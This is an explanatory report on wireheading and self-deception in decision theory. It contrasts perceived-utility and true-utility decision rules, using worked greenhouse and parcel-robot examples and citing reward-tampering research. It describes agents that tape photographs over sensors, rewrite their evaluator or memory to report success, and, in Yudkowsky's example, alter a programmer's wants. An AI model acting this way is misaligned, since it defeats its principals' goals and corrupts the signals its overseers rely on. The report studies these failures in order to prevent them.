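# Decision rules for agents that can corrupt their own utility function: wireheading and self-deception

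## Utility, reward and the ways an agent can corrupt its own measure of success

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, an animal or a program. An agent wireheads when it raises a measure of success by interfering with the measure or its inputs instead of achieving what the measure was meant to track. The word goes back to experiments on rats and reached artificial intelligence through science fiction. In self-deception, which is closely related, an agent acts to acquire a belief it has reason to think false, because holding it is rewarding. Both become problems for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, when an agent's actions can change its own mind or machinery.

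### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not stand for pleasure or money. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Preferences that fail those conditions may not pick out a best outcome.

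An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it also needs probabilities. Suppose a machine looks after a hundred seedlings in a greenhouse, and its utility function is the number still alive in the morning. The forecast is for frost. If the machine lights the heater, there is an 80% chance that the heater runs all night and 95 seedlings live, and a 20% chance that it fails and only 20 do. The expected utility of lighting the heater is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, added up: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80. Covering the seedlings with fleece saves 70 for certain, which gives 70. By this reckoning the machine should light the heater and accept the risk. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

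EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and *u* is the utility function. The probabilities are the agent's own, and they can be wrong. If the heater is in fact broken, lighting it was still the best choice on what the machine knew.

The probabilities come from a world model, the agent's internal account of how the world works, including parts it does not observe. Hibbard's example is Google's self-driving car of the mid-2010s. The car planned its route using a model that included one-way streets, speed limits and school zones, as well as the cyclists and traffic signals its sensors had just detected. The model did not include the hallways or computer systems of the office where a passenger got out. An agent can weigh only the consequences its world model can represent, and many models leave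 out changes to the agent itself.

An agent learns about the world through its history, the full sequence of its actions and observations up to some time. Some theorists define utility over histories. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), for example, scores the history at each step and adds up the scores, with later ones counting for less. Others define utility over states of the world, as in the greenhouse example. The choice matters because a function of the state scores the seedlings themselves, while a function of the history can score only what the machine did and what its camera showed.

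### Reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers train or build an agent to increase its reward, a number it receives as part of its input. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare reinforcement learners with utility agents. A reinforcement learner receives its reward from an external evaluator, either a human or a program, and tries to increase it. A utility agent calculates utility itself, based on its picture of the world, and tries to bring about states with high utility.

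Give the greenhouse machine a reward in place of its utility function. Each morning a program counts the seedlings in the camera image and sends the machine the total. The machine now ranks its actions by expected reward:

ER(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × P(*r* | *s*) × *r*

where the sum runs over outcomes *s* and rewards *r*. The seedlings matter in this sum only as one possible cause of *r*, and there are others. The machine could tape a photograph of a hundred healthy seedlings over the lens and leave the heater off. Say that 20 plants survive the frost. The expected reward is 100, which beats anything the heater can offer, and once the photograph is up the heater adds nothing. Scored by the number of living seedlings, the same action is worth 20.

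Designers still have good reasons to use reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers have to write a utility function by hand, which is hard for a goal as vague as making people happy. The function must also take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input, and if the agent uses a neural network, its designers may not understand that representation. To reward an agent, they only have to judge how satisfied they are with the result.

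Mathematically, reward is a special case of utility. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors recover the reinforcement learner by setting the utility of a history equal to the last reward received. An agent that maximises expected utility may therefore still tape a photograph over its own lens, depending on what its utility function takes as input. A function of the whole history can at least assign a different utility to histories in which the machine covered its lens, whereas a function of the last reward can't take that action into account.

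The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a well-known conjecture that maximising the expected sum of a received reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that formal results on the hypothesis typically assume that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and action. This assumption fails for agents that have to reason from a long history. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns only whether a stream of numbers can encode a goal, not what happens when the agent can tamper with the stream.

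The component that computes whichever number an agent maximises is called the evaluator. In a utility agent, it is an internal module. In a reinforcement learner, it is typically a program running on a nearby computer, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), though researchers often count it as part of the agent.

Much of the theory starts from AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, each with its own dynamics and rule for giving reward. Simpler environments start with exponentially higher probability. AIXI updates these probabilities on its observations by Bayes' rule,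 uses the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses as its world model, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so no computer can run it, and none of its computable hypotheses contains AIXI itself. Its hypotheses can therefore include a world in which covering a camera raises the reward, but not one in which an action rewrites AIXI. The standard version covers only agents that maximise an external reward, and Wyeth and Hutter extend it to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories.

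### The rats

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, was implanting electrodes in rats' brains to study an area that controls sleep. One electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what happened next. He put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A, and the rat kept going back there. By the next day he could steer it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

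Olds then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and electrical stimulation of its brain halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never went on to the food. Another rat, left alone with a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds. Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Some critics thought the current merely forced a movement, like a seizure. Olds answered in 1956 by showing that rats would learn a maze for the current much as hungry rats learn the same maze for food.

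Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors slightly exaggerate the story when they write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The claim about eating is well supported, and a later review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, also reports that rats chose the current over food and water. But when Olds switched off the current after half an hour, the rat at the lever pressed it about seven more times and went to sleep.

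The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven, who used it for people addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. In his 1969 novella, a man is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently having starved while the current ran. AI researchers borrowed the word for machines that take control of their own reward. The comparison with the rat is apt, with two reservations. First, the rat did not plan anything. An experimenter put the wire in, and the rat learned by trial what the lever did, whereas an agent with a good enough world model could work out beforehand that such a lever would increase its reward, and build one. Second, there is no sign that the rat was mistaken about the food. Something other than food was driving the signal that food normally drives, which requires no false belief.

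### Observations, beliefs and the evaluator

An agent can corrupt its measure of success at three points. One is its observations, which a photograph over the lens corrupts. In Everitt and Hutter's example, someone opens the fridge to check for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, puts an agent on a grid with one special tile. Stepping on that tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than it could earn by following the rules. The most extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite any observation before receiving it.

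The greenhouse machine could also leave the camera alone and corrupt its beliefs. It might delete the frost from its memory and write in that the heater ran all night. Until it next looked at the plants, it would estimate that 95 were alive. This is self-deception, and it works only if the machine also forgets having done it. The photograph works even if the machine remembers taping it up. The machine can go on collecting 100 a day from the counting program while knowing that most of the seedlings are dead. Altered observations deceive an agent only if it believes them. Philosophers know the human version as the experience machine, which offers its user a life of pleasant delusions.

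The machine could instead rewrite the evaluator, replacing the instruction "count the living seedlings" with "return 100". Its camera would still work and its memory would still be accurate, so its picture of the world would contain nothing false. It would recognise that every plant in a tray was dead and still score the tray at 100.

Published lists of these failures make finer distinctions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) says a reinforcement learner can corrupt the observations used to evaluate it, modify the reward function, hijack the reward signal or the place in memory that stores it, or, if the reward function is learned, corrupt the training data. In the AIXI tradition, the reward signal counts as an observation because reward arrives as part of the input. Corrupting the training data is a slow way of rewriting the evaluator. Corrupted beliefs matter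 for agents that compute their own utility, but the list reasonably omits them because a reinforcement learner's reward depends on the input it receives, not on what it concludes.

Researchers disagree on how much of this to call wireheading. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues used the word only for an agent that subverts evidence or reward coming from its environment. They treated an agent that rewrites its own goal as a separate problem that needed its own paper, because their proof that a suitably designed agent will leave its utility function alone does not show that it will leave its observations alone, as they say in a footnote. *AIXIjs* uses the word similarly, for taking control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. In 2021, however, Everitt and colleagues reported that "wireheading" sometimes meant tampering with the reward program or its output, and they discussed tampering with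 the program's inputs under a separate heading.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as a subset of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a reward). In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly, and a better specification fixes the problem. A wireheading agent instead interferes with the measurement, so improving the specification does not help if the agent controls the signal.

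From here on, this report uses "wireheading" in the broad sense, which covers interference with observations, beliefs or the evaluator. This puts problems with different remedies under one name, so it helps to identify which of the three the agent has interfered with in each case.

### What "true" means

The literature also uses the word "true" in two ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the true reward is what the designers intend, and the observed reward is what the agent receives after a "corruption function" has altered the true reward. For Everitt and Hutter, the true utility function likewise belongs to the principal, the person the agent acts for. In this sense, a wireheading agent has a corrupt reward, and so does the boat-racing program that went round in circles hitting obstacles because its designers had slightly misspecified the reward.

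From here on, "true utility" means only the value of what actually happens, measured by the utility function the agent has when it chooses. That function may poorly describe what anyone wanted. If the greenhouse machine's function counts green stems and the trays fill with weeds, its true utility is high even though the grower has no crop to sell. This involves no deception or malfunction. The narrower meaning separates the question of whether the agent has the right goal from the question of whether it pursues the goal it has. The second question is the subject here, though answering it alone may be of little use. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues judged their agents by the initial utility function, assuming it captured what the designers wanted, and conceded that protecting a bad one is "of little consolation".

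Even with a good utility function and an accurate world model, the greenhouse machine must still decide before the frost whether to maximise the number of seedlings that live or the number it will later count. It can predict that if it lights the heater, about 80 seedlings will live and it will count about 80. It can also predict that if it rewrites its counting module and goes idle, 20 will live and it will count 100. Both predictions are correct and involve no self-deception, but the two quantities rank the actions in opposite orders.

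## An agent offered a false belief that its goal is achieved

JGWeissman (2010) set out this choice in its simplest form in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a short post on the discussion site LessWrong. JGWeissman imagines a programmer who wants an agent to improve the world by the standard of some utility function. The programmer writes a routine, CalculateUtility, that works out the utility of the world from what the agent currently knows, and then has to decide how the agent should use the routine to choose actions.

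### The two rules

Under the perceived-utility rule, an agent searches its actions for the one after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest number. JGWeissman applies this rule to an agent with two options. Option A would make the agent believe that the world is in a state worth *u*<sub>FA</sub>, when the actual state is worth only *u*<sub>TA</sub>. Option B would produce a state worth *u*<sub>B</sub> and leave the agent with a correct belief about it. The values are ordered *u*<sub>TA</sub> < *u*<sub>B</sub> < *u*<sub>FA</sub>. The agent expects CalculateUtility to return *u*<sub>FA</sub> after A and *u*<sub>B</sub> after B, so it takes A, even though A produces the worse state.

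JGWeissman's remedy is for the agent to predict the state that each action will really lead to, run CalculateUtility on that prediction now, and choose the action whose predicted outcomes score highest on average. Under this true-utility rule, option A scores *u*<sub>TA</sub>, option B scores *u*<sub>B</sub>, and the agent takes B.

In symbols, the rules maximise these two quantities:

TU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

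PU(*a*) = Σ P(*c* | *a*) × *c*

TU is ordinary expected utility. PU has the same form as a reinforcement learner's expected reward, except that *c* runs over the numbers that the agent's own later calculation might return, and not over rewards from an outside evaluator. The later calculation can itself be written out:

*c* = Σ *b*(*s*) × *v*(*s*)

where *b* is the probability the agent will by then assign to each state, and *v* is whatever function its evaluator will by then contain. An agent can therefore push *c* up by corrupting *b*, which is self-deception, or by corrupting *v*, which is tampering with the evaluator.

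JGWeissman gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented for the greenhouse machine. Suppose it looks after ten trays of seedlings, its utility is the number of trays alive in the morning, and frost is coming. Option B is to light the heater, which will save six trays, so *u*<sub>B</sub> = 6. Option A is to leave the heater off and replace the frost forecast in its memory with a record of a mild night. All ten trays will die (*u*<sub>TA</sub> = 0), but the machine will believe they are all alive (*u*<sub>FA</sub> = 10). Under the true-utility rule, the machine compares 6 with 0 and lights the heater, while under the perceived-utility rule it compares 6 with 10 and replaces the forecast.

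Both versions of the machine have the same forecast and the same utility function. The one that erases its memory knows when it chooses that the trays will die. It forms its false belief only after it acts, so a better world model would not help and might only make it better at finding ways to deceive itself.

### A deception that may fail

Suppose now that the false memory takes hold with probability *p*, and that otherwise the machine goes on believing, correctly, that the trays are dead. Then

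PU(A) = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*

The heater still gives 6, so the perceived-utility rule picks the deception once *p* exceeds 0.6. TU(A) is 0 for every value of *p*, because *p* affects only what the machine will think. In general, the perceived-utility rule picks A when

*p* > (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>TA</sub>) / (*u*<sub>FA</sub> − *u*<sub>TA</sub>)

If three trays would survive the night without heating, for example, the threshold drops to 3/7, or about 0.43.

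The threshold also falls as *u*<sub>FA</sub> rises, and an agent that writes its own memories can choose *u*<sub>FA</sub>. A machine that could make itself believe it had a million living trays would attempt the deception even if the chance of success were just over six in a million. Capping utility limits this effect. If the cap is 10 and the deception achieves nothing real, the agent prefers any honest plan worth more than *p* × 10. But if the deception is certain to work, the agent prefers it to every honest plan worth less than 10.

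How long the false belief lasts matters in the same way. Suppose the machine calculates its utility on each of ten mornings and adds up the results. The heater gives a total of 60. The false memory gives 10 each morning until the machine finds the dead plants and nothing afterwards, so its total is higher than the heater's if the belief lasts more than six mornings. A perceived-utility agent therefore has a reason to stay away from the trays and disable the camera.

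### Editing the calculation

In a footnote, JGWeissman adds that a similar problem arises if the agent can modify CalculateUtility to return large values for states that would have come about anyway. The greenhouse machine does this when it rewrites its counting module to return 10 for any state and leaves the heater off.

As before, PU is 10 and TU is 0, but this time *b* is accurate and only *v* has changed. Protecting the machine's memory and camera against self-deception would therefore not prevent this version. The true-utility rule rejects both versions because it scores the predicted morning with the utility function the machine has tonight. That function gives ten dead trays a value of 0, whatever value a later one gives them.

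In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives a human parallel. Hibbard's world model predicts that becoming a methamphetamine addict would change Hibbard's motives, so that health and family no longer mattered. Hibbard judges that future by present motives, not by the addict's later indifference to the loss, and finds it bad. Theorists have proved versions of this result for idealised agents, but the proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

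### When the rules agree

JGWeissman says in another footnote that a designer might have expected the perceived-utility rule to work, since they built the agent to have beliefs that match the world. This expectation is mostly right, because each action gets the same score under both rules if the agent expects its later estimates to come from properly updating on evidence.

The reason is the law of total expectation, a standard result in probability. Take the heater again, and suppose the machine is unsure about it. There is an even chance that the heater runs all night, in which case nine trays live, and an even chance that it cuts out and only three do. The expected utility is 6. In the morning, before it looks at the trays, the machine will read a thermometer that shows "warm" 80% of the time if the heater ran and 20% of the time if it did not. After a "warm" reading it will put the chance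 that the heater ran at 80%, and will calculate 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. After a "cold" reading it will calculate 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. Tonight the two readings are equally likely, so the machine expects its later calculation to return 6 on average, which is what it calculates now. Writing *e* for the evidence and E for an expected value:

Σ P(*e* | *a*) × E(*u* | *a*, *e*) = E(*u* | *a*)

Evidence will move the estimate, but the agent cannot predict which way. Everitt and Hutter also use their fridge example to illustrate this. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

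The equation holds only if the agent expects to keep its present utility function, remember what it knows now, and update correctly on the new evidence. An agent that foresees corruption expects one of these conditions to fail. Everitt and Hutter represent the corruption of rewards with a "self-delusion function", which converts a state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. If that function leaves the reward unchanged in every state the agent might reach, maximising reward and maximising utility are equivalent.

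The rules can also choose the same action when their scores differ. A machine that always counts one tray too many adds 1 to every option's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the difference between PU and TU is larger for one action than for another, and by enough to reverse their order. In the example with the unreliable memory, the difference is 10*p* for the deception and zero for the heater, which is too small a gap to change the ranking when *p* is below 0.6.

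The perceived-utility rule is hard to catch in testing because an agent that follows it behaves exactly as a true-utility agent would until it finds a way to interfere with its own beliefs or evaluator. The true-utility rule also does not protect against corruption that the agent fails to foresee. If a prankster tapes the photograph over the lens during the night, both versions of the machine will believe the photograph and make the same mistake.

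### Using a function and mentioning it

The difference between the two rules is similar to the one philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. "Snow is cold" uses the word "snow", while "'Snow' has four letters" mentions it. A true-utility agent uses its utility function to evaluate the outcomes it predicts. A perceived-utility agent refers to its utility as "whatever my utility module returns" and tries to make that value large.

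Yudkowsky (2008) made this point before JGWeissman, in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculates an answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the other calculates an answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" Only the first can be wrong, because any answer the second gives becomes the correct one.

An engineer could build both greenhouse machines from identical parts, including the counting module and the world model, and change only how the planner is connected to the module. In the perceived-utility machine, the planner treats the module as one more object in the world, like the heater, and predicts what it will do tomorrow. Rewriting the module then looks like an easy way to get a good reading. In the true-utility machine, the planner uses the module as it is tonight to evaluate each plan's predicted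 outcome. When it evaluates the plan to rewrite the module, tonight's module counts no living trays in the predicted outcome.

This is a neater solution than punishing the machine for tampering or walling the module off, since it removes the motive to tamper. But it requires the right function to be in the module already. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose designers tried to build it to do what its programmer wants. It assigns +20 to a world in which the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 of X, and +60 to one in which the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 of Y. If X is hard to get and Y is easy (Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms), the AI will alter the programmer to want Y and then make a lot of it. The AI can do this while following the true-utility rule faultlessly, because the world really does end up in the state that its function scores at +60. Its function refers to the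 programmer's wants only by description, as "whatever the programmer wants", so the AI rewrites the programmer instead of itself.

### Caring about things outside the mind

All this assumes that a utility function can be about seedlings, but some people think an agent can only care about its own experiences. If they are right, the true-utility rule can only maximise those experiences.

De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals the mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of living humans is not. The outside world can affect your decisions only through your state of mind. Defenders of such functions conclude that your utility function must take a state of mind as its input, so when you choose between outcomes you can only be comparing the experiences you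 expect to have. If you say you would die to save other people, they answer that you must expect enormous satisfaction in the moments before death.

De Blanc doubts that anyone could fit a lifetime's worth of satisfaction into a few moments, but admits to having no good reference for that. The better reply is that the argument confuses the mind doing the imagining with the minds it imagines. To choose a plan, you imagine several futures it might lead to, give each a number, and average the numbers by probability. You could get the number for each future by subtracting your imagined self's pain from its pleasure, or by counting the people in that future, or the people with ice cream cones. All these calculations happen inside your mind, so their inputs have to be there too, but the inputs don't have to be taken from the imagined minds.

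One commenter suggested a defense of the view that perception determines utility. Perhaps you say you would die for others because it pleases you *now* to think of yourself as that sort of person. This may well be true of many people, but the pleasure then occurs at the moment of choice instead of in the predicted future, so the defense gives up the claim that you were comparing future experiences.

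Another commenter proposed a test in which your best friend is dying and you have two pills. Pill A cures your friend but leaves you convinced for life that your friend is dead. Pill B lets your friend die but leaves you convinced of a full recovery, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. If the friend's survival is worth 10 and death 0, pill A scores 10 and pill B scores 0 under the true-utility rule, and the scores are reversed under the perceived-utility rule. The commenter presumed that you would choose pill A. The case adds to JGWeissman's example by showing that an agent that follows the perceived-utility rule will pass up real successes it won't find out about, as well as accept comforting falsehoods.

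A third commenter objected that de Blanc had refuted nothing, since a function that counts the paperclips in one's field of vision is coherent. Such a function is coherent, but this doesn't undermine de Blanc's argument, which was against the claim that utility functions *must* be of this kind. The true-utility rule does, however, favor a pleasant delusion for any agent whose utility function really is about its own perceptions. To keep the greenhouse machine from deceiving itself, a designer needs both the true-utility rule and a function that scores the plants.

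### The objection from sense data

A harder objection also appeared under de Blanc's post. An agent has access only to its perceptions and its internal state, which can also be thought of as something it perceives. Its utility function can therefore take only perceptions as input. To calculate a utility function about the world, the agent must first reconstruct the world from its perceptions. So the world-determined functions it can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones.

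The premise is true, but "perceptions" could mean the ones the agent has had or the ones it is going to have. Write *h* for the agent's history so far. What a true-utility agent calculates is

Σ P(*s* | *h*, *a*) × *u*(*s*)

Everything here comes from past perceptions and the action under consideration, not from future perceptions. Suppose the greenhouse machine compares two plans. In both it tapes a photograph of healthy plants over the lens, but in only one does it light the heater first. From then on its camera will show the same thing under either plan, so a function of future camera images has to rank the plans equally. The machine can still work out that one plan leaves six trays alive and the other none, because it has already seen the forecast and knows what the heater does. This conclusion is about the trays, even though the machine reaches it using only sense data. De Blanc's reply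 therefore holds, and the subset that the objector dismisses is the part that matters.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns the reconstruction step into a design. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, *q*, from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*)

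where *z* runs over the sequences of hidden states that the model might have gone through. Hibbard's illustration is a pair of facts about the author's dogs. They are out of sight, and Hibbard is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. The belief rests on past observation, but what Hibbard values is the dogs' happiness, not the sight of them. Formally *u*(*h*) is still a function of the history, just as the objector said it would have to be. It needs the record of actions as well as observations, though. An agent that forgot having taped up the photograph could not tell it from a row of healthy plants.

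*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, another LessWrong post, explains why defining utility directly on the history is not enough. Such a function could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a complete program for a world, so the post instead proposes a utility function that takes the program and the agent's actions as input, works out everything that happens in that world, and scores the result. The agent then averages the scores over all the programs that fit its history, weighting them as AIXI does.

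The post's conclusion that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading is too optimistic, because somebody still has to write a function that can find the seedlings inside an arbitrary program. Hibbard is more careful, and concedes that the designer's description of an object may match nothing in the agent's learned model and that the method will not work in every environment. The objection from sense data still has some force, because an agent can aim at the world only through its model. If its past evidence was already corrupt, it will pursue the wrong state without deceiving itself.

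### Utility defined on options

A commenter on *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* thought that the true-utility rule followed from the definition of utility. The reasoning appeals to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent's preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. According to LessWrong's *VNM theorem*, if the preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, the agent must be choosing as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

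In this approach, an agent starts with preferences between the options it can choose, not between perceived outcomes, and the utility function records those preferences. *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), a LessWrong post from the following month, stresses that the numbers describe decisions and are not meant to measure well-being. The commenter argued that you therefore maximise expected utility by definition, and not perceived utility, unless your preferences depend only on your future perceptions. In thought experiments involving amnesia, the commenter would deliberately violate a version of the axioms restated in terms of future perceptions. An example from the discussion of de Blanc's post shows why. Someone offers you $100 to kill a person, after which a drug will make you forget it and you will never find out. If you considered only your future perceptions, the offer would look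 like a free $100.

The commenter is right about what the word means, but the definition can't settle which rule to build into a machine. PU is also an expected value, so an agent that maximises it has consistent preferences between gambles and satisfies all four axioms. Its utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is the number that its later calculation will return. By that standard, the greenhouse machine that erases its memory is rational and has an unusual goal. The programmer can object that this goal is not the one in CalculateUtility. JGWeissman's advice also depends on the goal, since it is addressed to those who care about states of the universe and not only about their own experience.

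Either way, the machine has to predict that if it chooses option A, the trays will die and it will believe they are alive. Another commenter argued that a rational agent could not do this, because it would have to infer both that A leads to *u*<sub>TA</sub> and that A leads to *u*<sub>FA</sub>.

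## An agent that cannot tell what is true from what it believes

A simple AI program stores its knowledge as a list of statements, such as "the parcel is at the depot". It treats everything in this knowledge base as fact and keeps no separate list of things it merely believes. In the comments on *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, the objector considered a program whose goal is one of these statements. Anything that writes the statement into the knowledge base then achieves the goal. The objector said that a typical AI system can't distinguish a true fact from a believed one and has no reason to.

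JGWeissman replied that the agent can infer, without contradiction, that option A leads to a state worth *u*<sub>TA</sub> and that it will afterwards believe the state is worth *u*<sub>FA</sub>. The second inference is about its future beliefs, and the agent can reason about these as it would about the beliefs of any other AI that might be wrong. The objector still did not see how a program could compute that it was going to believe something without already believing it, and asked for an example that did not involve an agent finding errors in its own reasoning and leaving them uncorrected.

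### A parcel robot with two kinds of memory

Suppose a robot has until evening to deliver a parcel. Its utility is 1 if the parcel reaches the address and 0 if not. It can carry the parcel there, which works nine times in ten, and it will know if it has failed. Or it can stay at the depot and write "delivered(parcel)" into its own memory.

In the first version of the robot, the memory holds only a list of facts. The robot predicts the result of an action by working out which facts will be on the list afterwards. Its prediction for writing "delivered(parcel)" in its memory depends on how the programmer described that action. If the description covers the effect on the list, the robot predicts that "delivered(parcel)" will be there, which for this robot is the same as predicting that the parcel will arrive. If the description covers only the effect on the parcel, the robot predicts that writing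 does nothing.

The second version can also store statements about its own beliefs at particular times. It predicts that if it writes the entry, it will falsely believe delivered(parcel) at time 2.

| What the robot can store | True-utility rule | Perceived-utility rule |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only, with writing described by its effect on memory | carry 0.9, write 1: it writes | carry 0.9, write 1: it writes |
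| Facts only, with writing described by its effect on the parcel | carry 0.9, write 0: it carries | carry 0.9, write 0: it carries |
| Facts and its own later beliefs | carry 0.9, write 0: it carries | carry 0.9, write 1: it writes |

The rules must give the same result in a robot that stores only facts, because both take their score from the same entry. So the objector is right that this robot can't recognise option A as a deception. It sees writing as either a very reliable delivery method or a waste of time. But the objector wrongly assumes that every rational agent has to be built this way.

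With the richer memory, a perceived-utility robot that would have carried the parcel stays at the depot instead, so the richer memory is not a safety feature on its own.

A robot could also be unable to represent its later self as mistaken. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example in memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about each other. A friend sees a box labelled as candy, but an observer knows it contains a pencil. In the full language, the programmer can write that the friend *thinks* the box holds candy, and the model predicts that the friend will guess candy. A cut-down version called memo-junior has only *knows*, which gives the friend the observer's information about the contents, so the closest available model predicts that the friend will guess pencil. A robot with the same limitation would predict that after writing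 the entry it would still know where the parcel was. Writing would then score 0 even under the perceived-utility rule, so the robot would deliver the parcel.

### Statements about belief

Logicians handle this with a belief operator. They write B*p* for "the agent believes *p*", and B*p* does not imply *p*. (In a logic of knowledge, K*p* does imply *p*, which is the difference between "thinks" and "knows".) Let *d* stand for "the parcel has been delivered by time 2", and let the subscripts mark the time of a belief. Before it writes the entry, the second robot is in this state:

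B<sub>1</sub>(not-*d* and B<sub>2</sub>*d*)

This is consistent, because the robot has a correct belief now and expects to have an incorrect one later. But if both subscripts are 1, the robot believes that the parcel is undelivered and also that it currently believes the opposite. In standard logics of belief, an agent has consistent beliefs and is right about what they are. Such an agent can't be in that state, because it would have to believe both *d* and not-*d*. The objector is therefore right to be puzzled about beliefs held at the same time, but not about present beliefs about future ones.

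English has the same asymmetry. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. This is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assertion and Belief* that the oddness disappears if you talk about someone else, or about what you failed to believe yesterday. The robot's statement is about tomorrow and has the form given in the title of Bovens (1995), *P and I will believe that not-P*.

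Moore also had an answer to the claim that a program has no use for the distinction between what is true and what it believes. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) quotes a 1902 passage in which Moore grants that you cannot, at any given moment, separate what is true from what you think is true. You can still distinguish what you *mean* by the two, because you understand the supposition that something you think is true is false. The second robot can make this distinction because its extra notation lets it represent the possibility that one of its beliefs will be wrong, though the notation doesn't make any of those beliefs more accurate.

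### Löb's theorem

Another commenter cited Löb's theorem and argued that if you prove you will answer "42", you should not conclude from this that the answer is 42. Martin Löb formulated the theorem in 1955 for formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it also proves *P*.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

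1. Construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
2. Suppose *S* is provable. The system can check that proof, so "*S* is provable" is provable too, and the two together give a proof of *P*. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is provable".
3. Now assume that the system trusts itself about *P*, meaning that it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Combined with step 2, this gives "if *S* is provable, then *P*", which is equivalent to *S*. So the system has proved *S*.
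4. Since it has proved *S*, it can also prove "*S* is provable", and *P* follows.

A consistent program that believes exactly what it can prove cannot adopt the general principle that whatever it proves is true. If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would prove everything, including that 0 = 1 and that the parcel has arrived. So it can't accept as a general rule the step from "I am going to believe this" to "this is true", which the objector thought an agent had to make.

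The objector is partly right. If a system proves only true statements and it proves that *P* is provable, then a proof of *P* exists, and the system will reach it eventually. An agent that predicts what its own reasoning will conclude from information it already has might as well draw the conclusion now. But the parcel robot is predicting what it will find in its memory after tampering with it.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent should distrust its conclusions. A system that has proved *P* can use *P*. It just can't guarantee in advance that its own proofs are sound, though a stronger system sometimes can. Few of a robot's beliefs about parcels are theorems. Most come from cameras and records and are uncertain, so it is more useful to ask how much an agent should trust its own later probabilities.

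### Trusting your later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984, the principle of Reflection. If Cr<sub>0</sub> is your degree of confidence now and Cr<sub>1</sub> your confidence at some later time, then

Cr<sub>0</sub>(*A* | Cr<sub>1</sub>(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

Briggs describes this as treating your future self as an expert. If you are certain that tomorrow you will be 70% confident of rain, you should be 70% confident today. If you are not sure how confident you will be, your confidence today should equal the confidence you expect to have on average, as the greenhouse machine's did before it read the thermometer.

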